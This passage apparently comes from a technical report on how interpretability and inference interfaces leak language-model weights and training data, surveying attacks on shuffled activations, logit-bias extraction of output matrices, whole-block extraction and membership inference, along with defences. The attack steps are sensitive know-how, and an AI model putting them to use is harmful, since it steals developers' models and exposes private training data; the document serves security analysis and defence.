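A block with a single neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose that it computes

*y* = 2 · max(0, *x*)

The block turns 1 into 2, and −1 into 0. An observer who assumes that *y* = *wx* gets *w* = 2 from the first token and *w* = 0 from the second. With more tokens, the observer would find the best straight-line approximation to the block, but not the weights inside it.

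Real feed-forward layers have matrices on both sides of the bend. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for GPT-2 as

GELU(*xW*_in) *W*_out

and for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 as

(σ(*xW*_gate) ⊙ *xW*_up) *W*_down

Here GELU and σ are non-linear functions, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Someone who sees only the block's input and output doesn't see the output of any single matrix, so they can't write down the linear equations. They could still try to fit the whole block by other methods, which this algebra neither helps with nor rules out.

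The two ends of the model are less well protected. The stream before the first block reveals the table of token vectors. Only normalisation and the output matrix separate the final stream from the logits, so an interface that shows both exposes the input and output of a linear layer. The token table and output matrix together contain nearly half of Pythia 160M's weights, but a much smaller share in large models.

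A developer who adds neuron activations to the display can also unintentionally expose both sides of a layer inside a block. In GPT-2's formula, the output of the feed-forward layer is the vector of neuron activations times *W*_out, so anyone who sees both can solve for *W*_out. The incoming weights are nearly as easy to recover, because a positive GELU output can come from only one input value. Every token on which a neuron fires therefore gives an exact equation for that neuron's incoming weights. In the gated design of Llama and Gemma, each activation is the product of two numbers, and only *W*_down can be solved for directly.

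| What the interface shows | What linear equations recover |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before and after each block | the table of token vectors, but nothing inside the blocks |
| Final residual stream and logits | the output matrix |
| Input, neuron activations and output of a feed-forward layer | both of its matrices, or one of three in gated designs |
| Input of an attention layer, with its queries, keys and values | the query, key and value matrices |
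| Combined results of the heads, and the attention output | the attention output matrix |

### Why shuffling the activations didn't protect them

Some encrypted-inference systems have already tried to expose activations while hiding weights. They are meant to let a client use a company's model without revealing the prompt to the company or the weights to the client. Encrypting the entire computation is slow, mostly because the non-linear steps take 75–90% of the time. Some designers therefore encrypt only the linear layers and let the client compute the non-linear functions on unencrypted activations. This makes inference tens of times faster, but it also shows the client the linear layers' inputs and outputs.

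To protect the weights, these designers have the server shuffle the numbers in each vector, using a new random order each time, before the client sees them. GELU applies the same function to each number regardless of its position, so the client can apply it to the shuffled vector and the server can restore the order afterwards. A vector of 100 numbers has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and the designers argued that no client could guess the right one.

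Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, showed that a client doesn't have to guess it. The client only needs to put the vectors from different runs into the same order, and this order can be arbitrary. The attack works like this:

1. The client sends the same prompt thousands of times. The activations should be identical each time, but the encrypted arithmetic works with a fixed number of binary digits and makes a random error in the last digit when it cuts off the rest. At the usual precision of 18 bits, this is an error of about four millionths.
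2. The client receives nearly identical vectors in different orders. Suppose that one run gives (0.75, 0.30, −1.20) and another gives (−1.19, 0.74, 0.31). The client matches each number with its nearest neighbour and rearranges the second vector to (0.74, 0.31, −1.19). For long vectors, a standard algorithm finds the matching with the smallest total squared distance.
3. The client stacks the rearranged vectors into *X* and *Y* and solves for *W* as before.

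The result is the weight matrix with its rows and columns in an unknown order. The huge number of possible orders doesn't protect the weights, because each layer's outputs are in the same order as the next layer's inputs, so the reordered model computes the same function.

The attack works only if the random errors are small but not zero. If the arithmetic were exact, every run would give the same row, and the client would have only one independent equation however many queries it sent. If the errors were large, the client couldn't match the numbers. Clients can't easily create small differences themselves, because a language model accepts only whole tokens. A protocol without random errors would therefore stop this version of the attack, but an attacker might find another way to get nearly equal activations, perhaps by using long prompts that differ in one distant word.

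Nearly equal rows also create the rounding problem described above. Li and colleagues dealt with it by discarding the weakest directions and using 16 times as many queries as the widest layer has inputs, which came to 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. Using OpenAI's prices for ordinary text, they estimated that these would cost under a dollar for either model. An encrypted service would probably charge more, but the price would have to rise enormously to deter an attack.

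At 18-bit precision, the matching was almost perfect. In the layers they checked, at most 4 out of 768 numbers, or 2 out of 2,048, ended up in the wrong place. At 14 bits, up to 2.5% did. The recovered weights mostly differed from the originals by between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², measured by the L1 norm, which is based on absolute differences. The effect of these errors shows up in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

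| Version of the model | Perplexity, Pythia-70m | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered weights | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered weights after brief fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The recovered GPT-2 was clearly worse than the original until the attackers trained it for a few minutes. After that, the two scored almost equally on this benchmark, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The original got no extra training, so the similar scores don't establish that the copy is as good at everything else. The copy would still be an excellent starting point for anyone who wanted to steal the model.

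Both models are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues say that accuracy tends to fall as models grow. The attack is also incomplete against systems that keep the multiplications inside attention private. In those systems the client doesn't see queries, keys or values, so it has to solve for products of matrices. For the product of the value and output matrices, the errors were below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and below 0.14 for GPT-2. Li and colleagues did not solve for the product of the query and key matrices, which in GPT-2 has 589,824 unknowns per head that must be solved together.

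Kim and Lee broke shuffling in a different way, in a system called SAFHIRE that lets the client send any input to each layer. They sent the same test inputs that would recover a layer through NNsight, and got back each column of the weight matrix in scrambled order. The random noise in the replies didn't protect the weights, because it has to stay below half a rounding step for decryption to work, so the client can round it away. For an image classifier with 21 linear layers, 5,712 queries gave the exact values in every column.

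The client still doesn't know which value belongs to which output, so it doesn't have a working copy of the model, but the values are enough to identify it. Kim and Lee could tell apart 20 separately trained versions of the classifier and traced 15 fine-tuned models back to their parents. To prevent this, they had to raise the noise to 1,000 times the limit, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 82.2% to 59.0%.

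It isn't settled which systems these attacks break. Li and colleagues say that PermLLM, STIP and Centaur let the client work on unencrypted activations. Kim and Lee write that STIP and Centaur keep intermediate activations hidden, and that PermLLM shuffles the tokens rather than the numbers within each vector. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, agree with Li and colleagues that PermLLM's user computes on shuffled, unencrypted data.

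Secret reorderings have also failed when the weights themselves are stored on untrusted hardware. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the reorderings layer by layer until all the weights leak. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain that reordering and rescaling a matrix's columns does not change the columns' directions.

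### Full exposure and narrower exposure

A developer that shows every activation in full has in effect published its weights, and the only remaining protection is contracts and trust in the people who get access. Limiting the number of tokens wouldn't solve the problem. To keep every matrix in Pythia 160M's blocks underdetermined, the developer would have to show all users combined fewer than 768 tokens, about a page of text. A single transcript of 10,000 tokens, the length discussed earlier for verbalisers, is more than three times what the widest layer requires. Researchers who record all the activations for an ordinary study therefore have enough data to solve for the weights, even if they never intend to.

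None of this applies to an interface that hides either the input or the output of every linear layer. Li and colleagues suggest doing this in encrypted systems by keeping the normalisation step private, which would slow them down only slightly. Their argument rules out only recovery by solving these linear equations, though they say it makes weight recovery impossible. The figures of a dollar's worth of queries and 3,072 tokens also don't apply to interfaces that show the residual stream at a few layers, or that return only probe scores and the results of patching experiments, but this doesn't prove that such interfaces are safe.

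Users can also recover weights by pooling the activations they see. If each user may watch one point in the model, one can record the input of a linear layer and another its output while both send the same few thousand tokens. Together they can recover the layer, which neither could do alone, so a rule about which activations to show has to account for the activations that all users can see combined.

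## What can be recovered from outputs, gradients and single blocks

If an interface hides either the inputs or the outputs of every linear layer, outsiders can't solve directly for the weights. Researchers have still recovered weights from gradients, from a model's output scores, and from the inputs and outputs of a single transformer block. They recovered much more when they could feed in any numbers they chose than when they could only enter text.

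### Gradients

A single gradient gives away a very simple model. Suppose a model multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d *x*_d

Raising any input *x*ᵢ by a small amount changes *f* by *w*ᵢ times that amount, so the gradient is the list of weights. An outsider who saw only outputs would need *d* queries to work out the weights, because each output is one number.

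Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, raised this as a problem for companies that want to explain a model's decisions but keep the model secret. A common kind of explanation, the saliency map, uses the gradient to mark the parts of an input that mattered most. They also showed how to recover a network with a hidden layer of *h* neurons:

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ max(0, *A*ᵢ · *x*)

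The function max(0, ·) is known as ReLU. It makes each neuron either on or off. A neuron that is on contributes *w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ to the gradient, and one that is off contributes nothing. Take this network with two inputs and two neurons:

*f*(*x*) = 2 max(0, *x*₁) + 3 max(0, *x*₂)

At the input (1, −1) only one neuron is on, and the gradient is (2, 0). At (1, 1) both are on, and the gradient is (2, 3). The difference, (0, 3), is the contribution of the neuron that switched on between the two inputs.

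In a larger network, many neurons may switch on or off between two distant inputs, so the attacker picks a line through the input space and keeps halving an interval on it until only one neuron switches inside. Repeating this for all *h* neurons takes on the order of *h* log *h* gradient queries. A jump of (0, 3) could also come from a neuron with the contribution (0, −3) switching off, so the attacker then solves 2*h* linear equations to determine the signs.

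With ordinary outputs, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to *d* × *h*, because the network has *dh* + *h* weights and each output gives only one number, while a gradient gives *d*. For a network with 768 inputs and 768 neurons, this simple count gives a minimum of about 590,000 ordinary queries or 769 gradients, not including the extra steps of the halving search. An attacker without gradients can estimate one by changing each input slightly in turn, but each estimate takes about *d* ordinary queries.

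The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and no more neurons than inputs, so it doesn't apply to the feed-forward layers in Pythia 160M, which have four times as many neurons as inputs. But Milli and colleagues also trained a copy to match the model's gradients. On two standard image datasets, this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than training on the model's answers, even when the attacker didn't know what type of model it was.

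In a language model, the weights closest to the output are the most exposed. The logit of a token is the dot product of the final normalised activation and that token's row in the output matrix. The gradient of the logit with respect to that activation is therefore the row itself. If an interface returned this gradient, about 50,000 queries, one per token, would yield Pythia's entire output matrix. Gradients at earlier layers mix the weights of all the later layers, so the individual weights are harder to separate.

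### Logits

An interface that shows only the logits still reveals the model's width and most of the information in its output matrix. Suppose that a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and that its output matrix is

```
W = | 1  0 |
    | 0  1 |
    | 1  1 |
```

A final activation of (2, 1) gives the logits (2, 1, 3), and (1, 3) gives (1, 3, 4). The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so the logits vary in only two independent directions, however many prompts an observer tries. The observer can count these directions without knowing *W* or the activations.

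Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this argument on real models. They put the logits from *n* prompts into a table *Q*. If *H* holds the final activations, then

*Q* = *WH*

and the rank of *Q*, its number of independent directions, can't exceed the model's width. Rounding errors add a little variation in every other direction, so they looked for the point where the variation suddenly drops. For a version of Pythia with a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 prompts were enough.

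On five of six open models, the estimate differed from the true width by at most one. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, whose width is 768 but was estimated at 757. Carlini and colleagues examined its final activations and found only 757 directions at normal precision. At higher precision they found all 768, but the model uses about a dozen of them so weakly that rounding normally hides them. The method therefore measures how many directions a model uses strongly enough to detect, which is usually its width.

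No commercial service they knew of returned full logits. But OpenAI returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they wanted to see more or less often. Suppose the likeliest token is *R*. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to four other tokens, which brings them into the top five, and reads off all five log-probabilities *y*. The difference between the logits *z* of token *i* and token *R* is then

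*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

Repeating this with other tokens gives all the logits for one prompt, up to a constant that doesn't matter. To find only the model's width, the attacker can stop once the number of tokens covered slightly exceeds that width.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
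|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | found but withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | found but withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The attackers recovered the output matrices of ada and babbage for under $20 in total. They chose not to recover the other three, to protect the weights.

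They recovered *WG*, where *G* is an unknown square matrix, rather than *W* itself, because a model that used *WG* and multiplied its final activations by the inverse of *G* would give exactly the same logits. For Pythia 160M, *G* would have 589,824 unknown entries, compared with about 38 million in *W*. Carlini and colleagues proved that outputs alone can never fully determine *G*, although they could in principle narrow it down to a rotation or reflection. Someone who could also read the final activations could solve for *W*, as described in the previous section. Storing weights in 4 or 8 bits, as companies often do, could also help an attacker, because very few choices of *G* would give a *W* made up only of permitted values. But finding one is computationally hard in general.

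The logits also reveal which kind of normalisation a model uses. GPT-2's normalisation removes one direction, while Llama's doesn't. Carlini and colleagues detected the missing direction in ada and babbage. A developer who wants to keep such architectural details secret therefore has to protect the logits too.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers don't specify what each company changed, but they suggest several defences. A company could stop customers from combining a bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. It could also replace the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, add noise to the logits, or add fake directions to the output matrix. In one test, adding fake directions made GPT-2's width appear to be 1,024.

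Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't keep the logits private if customers can still set a bias on tokens. An attacker can adjust the bias until a different token becomes the most likely, and the amount needed reveals the difference between the two tokens' logits. The most efficient version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were visible.

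Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go deeper than the output matrix. They listed five reasons why earlier attacks on small networks wouldn't work on commercial language models:

- Language models take whole tokens as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes.
- They use other non-linear functions than ReLU.
- They contain attention, normalisation and residual connections.
- They are far larger than any network that researchers had recovered.
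- Their interfaces return rounded outputs.

Attackers can extract small ReLU networks even without logits. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered image classifiers that returned only a label such as "dog" or "cat". The boundary between two labels bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, and attackers can work out the neuron's weights from these bends. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. But these networks had only 16 neurons per layer and four or six hidden layers, and the attackers could submit any numbers as input, with high precision.

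### Attention and feed-forward layers

In 2026, researchers overcame several other obstacles, at least for small parts of a transformer. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended the attacks on ReLU networks to many other non-linear functions, including GELU and SiLU, both common in language models.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single attention head is easy to recover. The softmax is the difficult part, but with only two tokens it becomes a simple function that the attacker can invert.

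Consider a head whose tokens are single numbers. Its score for each token is that token times *W* times the last token, and its output is the weighted average of the tokens times *v*. Suppose that *W* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, and that the attacker knows neither:

1. The attacker sends the single token 1. With nothing else to attend to, the head gives it a weight of 1 and returns 2, so *v* = 2.
2. The attacker sends the tokens 2 and 1, and the head returns 3.245. Dividing by *v* gives an average of 1.6225, so the weights were 0.6225 on the first token and 0.3775 on the last.
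3. The logarithm of 0.6225 / 0.3775 is 0.5, which is the difference between the two scores. That difference is also 2*W* − *W*, so *W* = 0.5.

With vectors of length *d*, each two-token query gives one linear equation, and on the order of *d*² queries are enough to recover the whole matrix. If the head's internal size *r* is much smaller than *d*, on the order of *rd* are enough. For the heads in Pythia 160M, where *d* is 768 and *r* is 64, *d*² is 589,824 and *rd* is 49,152.

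An attacker can't always separate the contributions of different attention heads. If two heads attend in exactly the same way, their contributions always add up in the same proportions, so the attacker can't use any query to tell which head contributed what. This protects the original weights, but a copy that merges the two heads works equally well.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked the other half of a block. GELU and SiLU curve smoothly rather than having a sharp corner where a neuron switches. If a neuron computes φ(*w* · *x*), its output curves only along the direction *w*, so the layer's second derivatives mix the directions of all its neurons. By measuring several such mixtures and finding the directions they share, an attacker can recover each neuron's incoming weights, except for the weight vector's overall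 scale and sign.

Hasan and Vassilev tested this on trained image transformers. Estimating the second derivatives took 2*d*² + 1 queries, where *d* is the number of inputs to the layer. These layers had only 64 inputs, so the total was 8,193. The recovered directions had an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. They then fitted the remaining weights and put the copied layer into the original classifier, which gave the same answer as before for more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise initially spoiled the attack, but taking larger steps between queries mostly restored it.

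The same formula gives about 1.2 million queries for a layer with 768 inputs, which is a lot but not impossible. An attacker with exact gradients would need fewer, for the reason Milli and colleagues gave.

### A whole transformer block

Recovering a whole block is harder than recovering its parts, because the output mixes the effects of attention and the feed-forward layer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered complete blocks with several attention heads, two normalisation steps, residual connections, and either a ReLU feed-forward layer or Llama's gated design. Their attacker knows the architecture, chooses the input vectors up to a maximum length, and sees only the block's output at the last token.

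The attack on a ReLU block goes like this:

1. **Find the combined effect of the heads.** The attacker sends several copies of one vector followed by zero vectors. Because the last vector is zero, all attention scores are zero and every head simply averages its inputs. Adding more copies makes the attention output grow in proportion. The feed-forward output barely changes, because normalisation keeps its input at almost the same length, so the attacker can tell the two apart.
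2. **Recover the feed-forward layer.** The attacker sends single vectors. Attention has only one place to look, so step 1 is enough to predict its output. The attacker can then calculate what went into the feed-forward layer and subtract to find what came out. They fit a network with twice the necessary number of neurons, merge the duplicates, and cut it down to the right size.
3. **Separate the heads.** Knowing the feed-forward layer, the attacker can work backwards from the block's output to the attention output. They then use short sequences, including pairs of vectors as in the single-head attack, to find each head's matrices.
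4. **Refine everything together.** The attacker adjusts all the weights until the copy matches outputs that they have already recorded.

In step 2, the attacker calculates both sides of the feed-forward layer, although the interface shows neither. Hiding the inside of a block therefore doesn't always prevent someone from calculating it.

Zheng and colleagues ran the attack 72 times on blocks of up to 1,049,088 weights, and it succeeded every time. The largest blocks took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight, depending on the design and the number format. Each answer is a vector of 256 numbers, so even in the case with the fewest queries per weight, the attacker received about 65 numbers for every weight.

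The accuracy depended on the precision of the target's arithmetic:

| Number format | Largest relative error in the copy's output |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit, FP16 | 0.11% |
| 16-bit, bfloat16 | 0.82% |

Companies normally run language models in 16 bits or fewer, so the last two rows matter most. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4%, so an error of 0.82% isn't much larger than the target's own rounding error. Individual neurons were less accurate, with errors of up to 8.9% in the smallest bfloat16 blocks. Such errors could add up over many blocks.

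Lin and colleagues extended extraction to several layers in November 2026. According to Zheng and colleagues, the method separates the layers by scaling the inputs up or down and studying how the response changes. It handles rotary positional encodings, a common way to encode token order, if the attacker knows their details. But the attacker has to see the final residual stream at every token, and the experiments used small artificial models and 128-bit arithmetic. That format carries about 34 decimal digits, compared with two or three for bfloat16, so the attack may fail on a model that runs at normal precision.

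### Why write access matters

Ordinary users of a language model can't carry out these attacks on blocks, because they can't send a zero vector or a pair of exactly opposite vectors as text. Hasan and Vassilev expect suitable access where a company runs a feed-forward layer as a separate module. An interpretability interface could also provide it. If the interface lets researchers overwrite the residual stream before a block and read it afterward, they have almost exactly the access that Zheng and colleagues assume.

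Letting outsiders both read and write the residual stream between blocks is riskier than allowing either alone, so a developer shouldn't approve the two permissions separately. Outsiders who can only read the stream see only the activations that real text produces, and no published attack recovers a block from those. If they can only write to it, they see only what remains of their changes after all the later blocks have processed them. The last block is an exception, since only normalisation and the output matrix separate it from the logits.

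An interface can allow useful experiments without this combination. In the Louvre patching experiment, for example, the researcher neither chose the numbers in the vector nor saw the output of a block.

Several differences still separate the attacks from a commercial model:

| | What the attacks have handled | A commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about one million weights per block | often hundreds of millions or more per block |
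| Weights | random for whole blocks, trained for small feed-forward layers | trained |
| Positional encodings | none for single blocks, known rotary encodings for small stacks | usually present, with details that may be secret |
| Depth | one block at normal precision | dozens of blocks |
| Inputs | any vector up to a maximum length | whole tokens, unless the interface allows writing |
| Queries | hundreds of thousands | whatever the developer permits |

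Size and training are probably the most serious of these obstacles. Each feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B has about 176 million weights, and nobody has shown that fitting a wider network and cutting it down works at that scale. Trained layers may also contain neurons that rarely fire or nearly duplicate each other, which seldom happens in layers with random weights. Zheng and colleagues leave trained language models to future work.

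Positional encodings look easier to overcome. Rotary encodings rotate the queries and keys, but a rotated zero vector is still zero, and a single token still receives all the attention. The first two steps of the attack should therefore work unchanged and recover the whole feed-forward layer, which usually holds most of a block's weights. Only separating the heads would need a new method.

Depth offers little protection if the interface lets an attacker read and write activations around every block, because the attacker can then recover the blocks one at a time. Under Zheng and colleagues' query schedule, recovering a ReLU block with the dimensions of those in Pythia 160M would still take about 1.4 million queries, and recovering twelve would take about 17 million.

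A developer could cap queries well below that, but a cap would also restrict honest research. A researcher who patched every number in fifteen ten-token prompts, at 92,160 runs per prompt, would make about as many queries as someone stealing a block. But the researcher would mostly write activations that came from real text, while the thief would write zeros, exact opposites and random directions.

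## What hiding the training record protects and what it costs

An outsider who recovered every weight of a model could run it, but still wouldn't know how the developer made it. The training record contains that knowledge, much of it in the form of small decisions. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, Ai2 used code only from GitHub projects with at least two stars, and Stack Exchange questions only if they had at least three votes and an answer with at least five, according to *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). Nobody could work out these thresholds from the weights, but a competitor who knew them could copy them quickly.

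| Part of the record | What a competitor could do with it | What an examiner could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data, filters and proportions | reuse the choices that worked | look for the source of a behaviour |
| Rewards and preference pairs | train similar behaviour into its own model | see what the developer rewarded |
| Code and settings | save months of tuning | repeat part of the training |
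| Checkpoints | continue training from an earlier stage | find out when a behaviour appeared |
| Logs of failed runs | avoid the same failures | see which problems the developer knew about |

The training record helps a competitor build its next model, whereas the weights give it one finished model that newer models soon overtake. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, call pretraining data a trade secret of the strongest models and note that few organisations can afford the experiments needed to find a good data mix.

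Developers also have legal reasons for secrecy, because a published list of training data would help rights holders find possible infringement. In two American cases, judges found that training on copyrighted text can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, point out that neither set of plaintiffs had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. A German court ruled that memorised text can infringe copyright both in a model's outputs and inside the model itself. That decision was under appeal when the paper was written.

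The training data may include private conversations or medical records, and just confirming that a document was used can expose someone. Charnock and colleagues warn that adversaries could exploit details of training choices, and that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them.

### Data proportions from the tokenizer

Some of the training record leaks no matter how carefully the developer guards it. Developers often publish the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so that customers can estimate the cost of a query. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. The order of the merges therefore depends on how common each pair was in that text.

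Hayase and colleagues work backwards from this order to the data mix. Suppose that the text was a mixture of English and code, with English making up a share α. The counts here are invented:

| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 5 |
| two spaces | 1 | 45 |
| "i" and "n" | 24 | 8 |

If the first merge was "th", that pair must have been at least as common as two spaces:

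30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ α + 45(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 0.58. If the second merge was two spaces, ahead of "in", then

α + 45(1 − α) ≥ 24α + 8(1 − α)

and α ≤ 0.62. Two merges have narrowed the share of English to between 58% and 62%.

A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and outsiders have to count pairs in their own sample texts, so some of the inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and find the shares that minimize their total size. When they tested this on their own tokenizers, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages. It was about 1.3 points for mixtures of five sources such as books, web pages and academic papers, which share much of their vocabulary.

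Researchers who inferred training data from tokenizers estimated that 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English. They estimated that books made up 23% of the data for the tokenizer of Meta's first Llama model, while Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's training data. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer and the model on different text. The method therefore reveals the tokenizer's data, which is only a guide to the model's.

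Tokenizers can also reveal individual sources. A rare string becomes a token only if it occurs often enough, so a token that is common on one website and rare elsewhere suggests that the developer used that site. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, tested this on 4,133 websites. They measured AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen site that was used than to one that wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The test reached 0.75 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.875 for 200,000. It assumes that the outsider can train comparable tokenizers on similar text. Deleting rare tokens weakened the signal, but they had to delete about 115,000 to lower the AUC to 0.59.

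A developer can keep its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did from Claude 3 onwards. Exposing inference makes this harder, because an interface that returns activations for each token reveals where the tokens begin and end. Users could reconstruct much of the vocabulary by sending enough text.

### Memorised text

A model that has seen a passage many times may give each next token a probability close to 1. If the probability is 0.99 for every token, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row is

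0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If each token has a 0.5 probability of matching, the chance of the full match is about 10⁻¹⁵. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that the passage was in the training data.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3, and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. In most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books, they recovered 10% or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 and its successors had memorised some books heavily, and that one opening passage was enough to reconstruct one of these books.

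This channel mostly exposes famous texts, which occur many times on the web. It reveals little about how the training data was filtered, the proportions in which it was mixed, or the rewards used in training. The autoencoder output that named the fictitious study suggests that activations might reveal more, but ordinary pretraining text may leave fainter traces than documents that a model's creators planted.

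### Membership tests

An outsider can also test whether a particular text was in the data when the model can't recite it. The simplest test uses the model's average loss on the text:

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log P(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)

where *T* is the number of tokens. Models usually have a lower loss on text they were trained on, but they also have a low loss on any text that is easy to predict. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a common correction, which compares the loss with that of a reference model. Suppose that a news article has a loss of 1.9 on the target and 2.6 on the reference, and that a formulaic legal notice has 0.8 on both. The notice has the lower loss, but only the article gives a reason to suspect training.

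These tests work poorly on pretraining data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to compare models that had seen a text with models that hadn't. Even with this advantage, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. Repetition helped the attacker, and for one small model, AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

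Shi and colleagues tried 18 tests for detecting training data on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Collections of school maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. When the texts used in training also differed in other ways from those that weren't, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, so a test that seems to detect training data may instead be detecting a difference in style or date.

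Results on closed models call for caution because outsiders can't check which texts were in the training data. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) tested GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku using only the models' text output. They detected an average of 42% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

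It isn't clear that access to a model's internals makes it much easier to tell whether a text was in the pretraining data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, concludes that access to activations or gradients makes stronger tests possible. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) found that gradients for training texts differ in size, location and concentration from those for new texts, although its gradient-based test transfers less well between datasets. But *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that a test using only output text did at least as well as the best white-box tests. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) found that another text-only test matched or beat many that use logits.

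The evidence is clearer for fine-tuning data. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called the router uses each token's activation to choose which few of many sub-networks process the token. Adding the router's choices to a strong set of output-based tests raised the detection rate by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points, at a false-positive rate of 1%, in all nine combinations of model and data. For one model fine-tuned on scientific papers, the rate rose from 86.9% to 95.3%. The gain was just as large when the router's weights were kept fixed during fine-tuning, so the router needn't have memorised anything itself. The signal was already in the activations, and an interface that showed those would leak it too.

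The attacker had the public base model and could practice by fine-tuning copies of it. These conditions fit a hospital that fine-tunes an open model on patient records. The attack would be harder for an outsider if the base model had never been released.

### Signs of an update

Users can also detect when a developer has trained a model further. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. These fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers repeat the request and average the results. They then compare the averages *a* from two dates over *n* tokens:

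*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ | *a*ᵢ(before) − *a*ᵢ(after) |

If three tokens averaged −1.00, −2.00 and −3.00 before and −1.02, −1.90 and −3.06 after, then *S* is 0.06. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain this difference by pooling all the samples, splitting them at random many times, and counting how often a split gives a difference at least as large.

The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and running it hourly at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They couldn't tell what had changed, and the test results can look the same for a new model as for new hardware.

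Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) showed in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that full logits could narrow down which model produced them, because a model's output matrix determines the directions in which its logits can vary.

| Logits | Directions in which they vary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | no update |
| changed | same | a new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the output matrix alone |
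| changed | changed in a few directions | light fine-tuning with a small add-on matrix |
| changed | changed throughout | full fine-tuning |

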